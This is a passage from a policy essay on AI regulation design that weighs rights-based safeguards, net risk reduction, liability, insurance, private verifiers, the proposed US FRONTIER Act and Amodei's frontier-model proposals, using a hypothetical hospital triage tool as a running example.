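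Smuha and Yeung are right to distrust a single total, but a regulator can still count violations of rights. For example, it can count how often a tool ranks patients of one ethnicity too low, or how many people asked for an explanation and never got one. These counts are useful evidence about rights even if nobody can convert them into an equivalent number of deaths.

The Act itself makes some trade-offs. For example, it bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that severity comes first under the Act and probability second, and that a system's purpose also matters. On this reading, some offsetting is lawful, but calculating expected harm can't determine how much.

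### Safeguards owed to a person

Kaminski argues that regulating AI through risk hides harms that are hard to quantify and people who are already marginalised. It can also present policy decisions as technical ones. And it tends to lead regulators to fix a technology without considering whether people should use it at all. A shared baseline partly answers the last criticism, because it compares the triage tool with having no tool. The other criticisms apply fully to net risk reduction. For example, if a formula counts patients the tool misranks but not patients it humiliates, the decision to leave out humiliation looks like a technical detail.

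Suppose a program correctly refuses a woman's application for public benefits. Explaining the refusal to her takes an official ten minutes and prevents no error. A calculation of net risk reduction would therefore count the explanation as staff time spent for no benefit, but she may still be entitled to it. Smuha and Yeung note that Article 86 of the Act lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The article applies to most of the uses in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights, though other laws can make exceptions.

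An engineer who removed the explanation because it didn't lower the error rate would have misunderstood its purpose. The same applies to removing a record that the woman needs for an appeal, or a review by a human official where the law gives her a right to one. These safeguards may also reduce errors, since a person who was wrongly refused might spot the mistake, but the woman is entitled to them even if they don't.

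In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) criticised the first draft of the EU's AI Act for giving people no right to contest a decision or seek redress. They described fundamental rights as claims with a special moral and legal status, which may be interfered with only when necessary and proportionate to a narrow purpose. The final Act added a right to an explanation and a right to complain to an authority.

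Even so, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Only some deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Smuha and Yeung expect this assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it for deployers.

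Article 14 requires human oversight with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risk, so a regulator can fairly ask whether the oversight does this. A nurse who checks rankings all day is there to reduce errors across all patients, whereas a doctor who reconsiders one patient's ranking at her request may be giving her something she is owed.

### The draft standard's annex on rights

The committee writing prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, has to turn the protection of rights into requirements that providers can carry out. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no other EU product standard of this type covers fundamental rights, and the task is new for the bodies that assess products. The draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

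Annex C of CEN-CENELEC's draft addresses rights. One section covers how the protection of rights varies, and another covers how to set acceptance criteria for interferences with them. The more detailed contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows that the annex also covers who is legally bound to respect rights, the scope and character of each right's protection, and how to assess the extent of an interference.

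A separate section on acceptance criteria suggests that the committee doesn't expect providers to treat a privacy violation as just another injury. Assessing the extent of an interference also fits with ranking harms by severity. But no heading covers whether benefits to some people can offset an interference with other people's rights, a question that a provider of tool B would need to answer.

The annex is also "informative", which means that a provider can follow the standard without adopting the annex's advice. Article 9 still requires every provider of a high-risk system to consider risks to fundamental rights, whether or not the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the provider directly. A private company would therefore have a poor excuse for ignoring those risks if it argued that the Charter is addressed mainly to public institutions.

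The standards bodies' own rules call for objectively verifiable requirements and test methods, but most of their committee members are engineers and computer scientists with little training in human rights law. Smuha and Yeung also warn that these committees may be tempted to choose the requirements that are easiest to test.

### Offsetting within limits

A regulator can avoid putting a value on rights by offsetting only harms of the same kind, among people who face the same risk. It would subtract deaths caused from deaths prevented, do the same for delays, and report privacy violations separately. The alarm's 12 patients saved and 4 harmed could still be combined if the harms were alike. Tool B would need separate totals for patients who speak the hospital's language and patients who don't.

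If a safeguard prevents ten deaths and causes thirty short delays, somebody still has to decide whether to keep it, because the totals are kept separate. That decision is easy, and in harder cases deciding openly is better than hiding a weight in a formula. Limiting the comparison to the same individuals would be too strict, because it would rule out the alarm and even driver-side airbags.

Some protections should also be minimums that a system must meet regardless of its benefits elsewhere. Gasiola and colleagues argue that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose. On that view, a company whose hiring tool rejected everyone of one religion couldn't defend it by showing that it judged all other applicants more accurately. But they accept that a very low probability of such harm might justify strict requirements instead of a ban.

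That exception is necessary because life is a fundamental right, and every method of triage, including doctors working alone, will sometimes lead to a patient's death. A minimum that forbade any risk to a right would therefore forbid emergency medicine. Minimums work better as rules about conduct, such as "give the patient an explanation" or "don't rank patients by religion", which an inspector can check without estimating a probability. Legislators should keep them few, because turning every useful safeguard into a minimum would create another checklist.

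EU lawmakers already use a test for measures that limit rights, and it differs from netting. In its privacy guidelines, the EU's data protection supervisor first asks how far a measure would achieve its objective, and then how extensively and intensely it would interfere with privacy (EDPS, 2019). In its *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025), the European Commission also asks whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

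Respect for people's rights is another reason to test whether safeguards work, and whether less intrusive ones would work as well. Suppose a hospital records every conversation in its waiting room to detect patients who are getting worse. If the recordings help nobody, nothing justifies the intrusion. If they save ten patients but a simple wrist sensor would save the same ten, the hospital should use the sensor, even though the recordings also produce a net reduction in injuries.

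### What a regulator can still test

A regulator could identify which safeguards are owed to a person by asking whether someone the system treated correctly would still have reason to complain if the safeguard were missing. The woman whose application was rightly refused would have reason to complain if nobody explained the decision, but a patient whom the tool ranked correctly would have no reason to complain about a missing blood pressure alarm.

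| Safeguard | Owed to a person? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure alarm | No | Whether it prevents more harm than it causes, in each group |
| Second automatic check | No | How many errors it catches that the first check misses |
| Nurse who confirms rankings | Usually not | How many wrong rankings she corrects |
| Explanation of a decision | Often | Whether it is accurate and the person understands it |
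| Human review on request | Where the law grants it | Whether the reviewer can change the decision |
| Record for an appeal | Where an appeal depends on it | Whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision |

Most of the safeguards in the triage example can therefore still be judged by whether they reduce harm. Companies that sell oversight software, or officials used to a procedure, may be tempted to protect the software or procedure from that test by calling it a right. They should have to identify who could claim the right and which law supports the claim.

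A safeguard owed to a person also needs testing to see whether it serves its purpose. A hospital could ask patients to repeat an explanation in their own words, and rewrite it if they can't. It can also look for the least harmful way to give the explanation. Explaining a ranking at the desk makes the next patient wait longer, so a nurse could explain it after treatment, which can respect the first patient's right without delaying the second.

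## Rules that combine required safeguards with credit for lower risk

After deciding which safeguards to require and which to test, a regulator has to decide what a company gains from a good test result, such as fewer inspections or permission to leave out a required safeguard. Most serious proposals combine required safeguards with some reward for lower risk, but they differ in who has to prove what and in how they can fail.

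### Replacing a required safeguard

An *equivalence clause* in US aircraft rules lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify a design that doesn't comply with one of its rules if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer has to propose the substitute and show that it is as safe as what the rule requires.

A similar clause for AI could let a company that makes a hospital triage tool replace the nurse who confirms every "not urgent" ranking with an automatic check with its own sensor. Suppose the nurses are known to catch 60% of wrong rankings. If the automatic check catches 70 out of 100 known errors, the company can be 95% confident that the check does better than the nurses. If it catches 21 out of 30, which is also 70%, the sample is too small for that level of confidence.

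The EU AI Act gives companies less freedom. A provider can depart from a harmonised standard, but it must still meet the Act's own requirements, so it can't offer a lower error rate in place of automatic logs. Article 41 comes closest to the aircraft clause. It lets the Commission issue "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing, and a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution meets the Act's requirements at least as well. But most providers of Annex III systems would keep that justification in their own files, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA to agree before it can sell the design.

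An equivalence clause works badly if nobody has measured how well the original safeguard works. A company could then assume that nurses catch very few errors and easily beat that figure. It also matters who checks the proof. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, official reviews criticised how the FAA oversaw those employees. The clause also gives a company that halves the risk no more credit than one that only matches the old safeguard.

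### Lighter supervision for lower risk

A regulator could instead require a minimum set of safeguards from everyone and supervise companies less closely if independent tests show that their products are low-risk. Coglianese and Crum suggest roughly the reverse, supervising companies more strictly after a poor record. A company with known problems might have to monitor its AI more often, disclose more test results or get the regulator's approval for its risk management plan. This works if the regulator finds out about failures. In triage, many wrong rankings go unnoticed, so it is safer to make the company prove that its risk is low before relaxing supervision.

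The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most capable AI models, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess catastrophic risks. The organisation would decide how often to report based on how severe the risks were and how they were changing, but would have to report at least every six months.

Lighter supervision can leave a new danger undetected, as it did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Suppose hospitals use triage tool B for 100,000 patients a year, and an update raises its harms from 45 to 80 per 10,000 patients, or 350 extra harms a year. If only an inspection would reveal the problem, it would last six months on average under yearly inspections and cause 175 extra harms. Under inspections every three years, it would last 18 months on average and cause 525. A regulator should therefore reduce paperwork and routine visits for low-risk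 companies, but keep collecting their incident data and testing every major update.

### Legal protection for good test results

A law that protects companies in court for adopting a framework could make that protection depend on test results instead. After an injury, the company would have to prove that the version of its product involved had met the regulator's limit in an independent test. The court would then presume that the company had been careful enough unless the injured person showed otherwise.

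*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about relying on test results. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model can pass a test and still behave dangerously in everyday use. This is a strong objection to protecting the maker of a general-purpose chatbot on the basis of a few test scores. The objection is weaker for a triage tool, because testing it on a large random sample of patients can reveal its error rate even if nobody understands how it works. But if the test included only adults, the company should get no protection when the tool misranks a child.

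A single pass mark also gives companies little reason to improve once they have passed. With a limit of 50 harms, tool B's maker would get the same full protection at 45 harms as at 30. The law could offer stronger protection for better results. It should also withdraw protection if the company learns of a fault and doesn't fix it. Otherwise, a good average could excuse injuries the company could easily have prevented.

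### Review dates for safeguards

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that laws written before anyone understood AI's risks might have been ineffective and created low-value compliance work. One remedy is to set a review date for each required safeguard and end the requirement then unless someone has shown that the safeguard works.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal both call for regular reviews, but neither would automatically drop a safeguard that doesn't work. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year and the size thresholds for coverage at least every two years. They could only raise the thresholds, so a review could release developers from the law but not bring in smaller ones. Anthropic proposes a yearly review of which developers a law covers.

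An automatic rule could easily drop a good safeguard. Suppose a triage tool harms 60 patients in 10,000 without its low blood pressure alarm and 52 with it. A study with 10,000 patients in each group would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the difference, so the rule would probably drop the alarm. For an 80% chance, the study would need about 137,000 patients in each group. The rule should therefore drop a safeguard only when a study was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit and found none.

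A regulator should review safeguards one at a time and test the remaining system after each change. If two checks catch the same errors, removing either one alone makes almost no difference, so each looks useless, but removing both eliminates all the protection they provided. Logs need different treatment because nobody could carry out the reviews without them. Safeguards that the law guarantees to individuals also need different treatment.

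If the company pays for the studies, it has a reason to run a small study of any safeguard it dislikes and report no effect. If the regulator pays, it may have the money to test only a few safeguards a year. A group of hospitals could share the cost and publish the results for every supplier.

### Private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses several private regulators to achieve them (*Regulatory Markets*, 2023). AI companies buy regulation from one of these regulators, which turns the outcomes into technical requirements and loses its licence if it can't show that its approach achieves them. For triage tools, the government might set a limit of 50 harms per 10,000 patients, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest reliable way to keep tools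 below it.

This arrangement rewards whoever finds a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. But the companies choose and pay the organisations that regulate them, so they may prefer a lenient one. The proposal is meant to stop private regulators from competing on safety by requiring each to meet outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. For this to work, the government needs enough expertise to judge the regulators, and both they and the companies have to believe it would withdraw a licence.

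*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should pay private regulators. In the model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour is a poor incentive, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators then have less reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught. The principle is sensible, but the government can apply it only if it eventually finds out what the regulators missed.

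American legislators have started to use parts of this idea under the name *independent verification organisations*. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for this approach, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of them and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill under which the state sets safety goals and companies can volunteer to have products verified. As with workplace certification, verified products could look better than others because companies with better products are more likely to volunteer.

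California has gone further, but its laws may reward good procedures rather than lower risk. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on designating verification organisations and another that bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered AI audits starting in 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A company with good procedures could therefore pass such an audit even if its product were dangerous.

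The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, comes closer to judging risk (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers whose revenue exceeded $5 billion over three years, and who spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would need a verifier. The bill covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover ordinary triage errors.

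The bill also requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is a weak test for a very useful product. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion could pass despite a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $200 billion. It could pass even if the developer skipped a cheap safeguard that would cut the chance to 1%, though British safety law would require that safeguard.

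The bill handles one baseline problem better. It excludes risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too, and the accepted level of risk wouldn't rise with each new release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too risky, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored an adequate recommendation to fix it. This gives the verifier a reason to look for problems, but also to recommend every safeguard it can think of, since a long list could protect its licence after an accident. Officials should ask how much each recommendation would reduce risk, or a law focused on results could still lead to long lists of safeguards.

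King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because verifiers can adapt as AI changes, while technical standards written into law can't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews another federal framework, questions whether a private market is necessary when there are only about five leading developers. A government team might be faster and more independent. A verifier that lost one developer could lose a fifth of its market, which gives it a strong incentive to please developers. The same review warns that a deadline would let developers release a model if the government's testers hadn't finished, so the rule's strength would depend on the testers' capacity. Private verifiers make more sense for products like triage tools, which many companies could sell.

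### Liability and insurance

Liability makes companies pay damages for harm, though the injured person has to prove the injury and usually that someone was careless. A company with a safer product should pay less. It can choose its own safeguards and gains from every injury it prevents, whereas a rule with a pass mark rewards it only for reaching that mark.

The incentive is weaker if many victims never claim compensation. At €50,000 per harm, a safeguard that prevents ten harms is worth €500,000 to society. If only one harm in ten leads to a payment, the safeguard saves the company €50,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on the safeguard.

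It can also be hard to decide who should pay. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer of an AI model may know its limits but not how customers will use it. A business that adapts the model for hospitals may not fully understand either the model or the hospitals, and the hospital may not know about faults that arose earlier. If one of them had to pay for everything, it would be paying for risks it couldn't see or control. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

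If companies had to buy insurance, victims could still receive money after a company closed, which would have helped the owners of New Zealand's leaking homes. The insurer would also have a reason to test the product before setting a premium. It could probably test a triage tool, since a few thousand patients are enough to distinguish tool A from tool B. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI products since 2018.

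Insurers find broader AI risks much harder to price. An insurer that relied on SaferAI's ransomware estimates, for example, could set a premium ten times too low. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

Insurers also depend on customers not all having losses at once. Reed and colleagues don't discuss insurance, but they warn that AI agents with similar training may make the same mistakes, and that many firms rely on the same few suppliers. An insurer that covered 100 hospitals with the same triage software could face claims from all of them after one bad update.

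### Two designs and the three tools

The three triage tools harm 90, 45 and 28 patients in every 10,000, compared with 60 for doctors alone. Suppose one regulator requires a log and a way for nurses to overrule the software, and refuses any tool that harms more patients than the doctors do. It supervises a tool less closely if independent tests show that it harms fewer than 40 patients in every 10,000. Another regulator's only rule is that each company pays €50,000 for every patient its tool harms.

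| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards with lighter supervision | Refused | Ordinary supervision | Lighter supervision |
| Liability when every harm leads to payment | €4.5 million | €2.25 million | €1.4 million |
| Liability when one harm in ten leads to payment | €450,000 | €225,000 | €140,000 |

Both designs favour tool C, provided it has the required log and override, and neither gives tool A credit for its twelve safeguards. But liability might not keep tool A out of hospitals. When only one harm in ten leads to payment, liability costs the company €45 per patient, which it could perhaps add to the price.

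Liability could also discourage hospitals from using the safer tools. Suppose the hospital pays for a doctor's mistake only if the doctor was careless, as in 20 of the doctors' 60 harms. The hospital would then pay €1 million per 10,000 patients for doctors' mistakes, less than the full liability for tool B or tool C. If the companies passed their liability costs on to the hospital, it might keep using doctors alone and harm more patients. A fair comparison needs the same liability rule for software and doctors.

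### The case for regulating management

Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules, which, unlike most of these designs, do not require a trusted measurement. As evidence that such rules can work, they cite lower toxic air pollution in US states that adopted pollution-prevention planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after rules required food companies to analyse the hazards in their processes.

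These results are encouraging, but researchers could find them only because someone had measured pollution and counted illnesses. They support using management-based rules for companies and having someone else measure the results. An AI regulator could require companies to plan where it can't yet set a reliable limit, and collect the data it would need to set one later.

Coglianese and Crum leave room for this kind of mixture. They say a management-based rule could require a company to test, before deployment, whether its AI makes more serious mistakes than the people it replaces. For triage, the company would have to compare its tool with doctors as part of its planning. One of the narrower rules they would allow might require a chatbot to provide crisis hotline information when someone asks it for instructions on self-harm.

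Coglianese and Crum also give an example of how reviewing a plan might prevent harm. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her. They think an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented her death, but the example shows how a good reviewer can improve a test as well as check that it took place.

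### How outcome duties soften

A law that at first requires results can gradually become a law about how organizations are managed. Reed and colleagues trace this change in UK financial regulation and in data protection. On paper, a firm that fails to achieve a required outcome breaks the rules, whatever the cause. The Dutch data protection authority took this view of the country's tax office, whose scoring system had flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority rejected the tax office's argument that no person had decided to discriminate.

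Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies may state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to correct a failure going forward. Regulators also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, because governance can reduce risk but not eliminate it. In practice, firms owe "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. Reed and colleagues' evidence is mainly legal texts and enforcement policies rather than a count of penalties, so it doesn't show how often regulators are lenient.

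Any of the designs that depend on results could end up requiring only safeguards. Suppose a law limits triage tools to 50 harms, and the regulator publishes a guide that recommends twelve safeguards. If following the guide protects tool A's maker from any consequence for exceeding the limit, the twelve safeguards have replaced the limit.

A company that followed official advice should pay a smaller fine than one that ignored it. But the regulator can reduce the fine and still withdraw the reward. Tool A's maker might pay no fine for its honest mistake and still lose lighter supervision, legal protection or permission to sell the tool until the tool gets below the limit.

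### Amodei's proposal for frontier developers

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a broader mixture for the most advanced AI models. It outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require developers to disclose serious incidents and to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block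 a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

A developer that passes may continue, so one that greatly reduced its risk would gain no more than one that just passed. The proposal also requires someone to define "unacceptable". Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but even a fair process needs a standard to apply. Current estimates of the risk of catastrophic misuse are too uncertain to set a precise limit. Legislators could begin by specifying test results that would require a developer to stop, while outside evaluators look for dangers the tests miss.

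Amodei also argues that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. This is a claim about net risk reduction, but nobody can observe the world it uses as a baseline. Anthropic's safety practices may influence its competitors, but its success may also make them move faster, a tension Amodei acknowledges. A regulator couldn't sensibly reward a developer for the difference between these effects, but it could reward a measured improvement in a particular model's safeguards.

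Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can generally exceed, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This would prevent a weak federal law from overriding stronger state laws, but it could leave developers with several sets of tests. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has complained of a similar problem with California's new auditing laws.

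Amodei has suggested a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. A fixed wait is easy to check, but it treats a model with good test results the same as one with bad results. Legislators could set a minimum wait and extend it until outside evaluators had finished their tests and the developer had fixed any serious problems they found. Developers would then have a reason to give evaluators access early, and couldn't start using the model just because the evaluators had run out of time.
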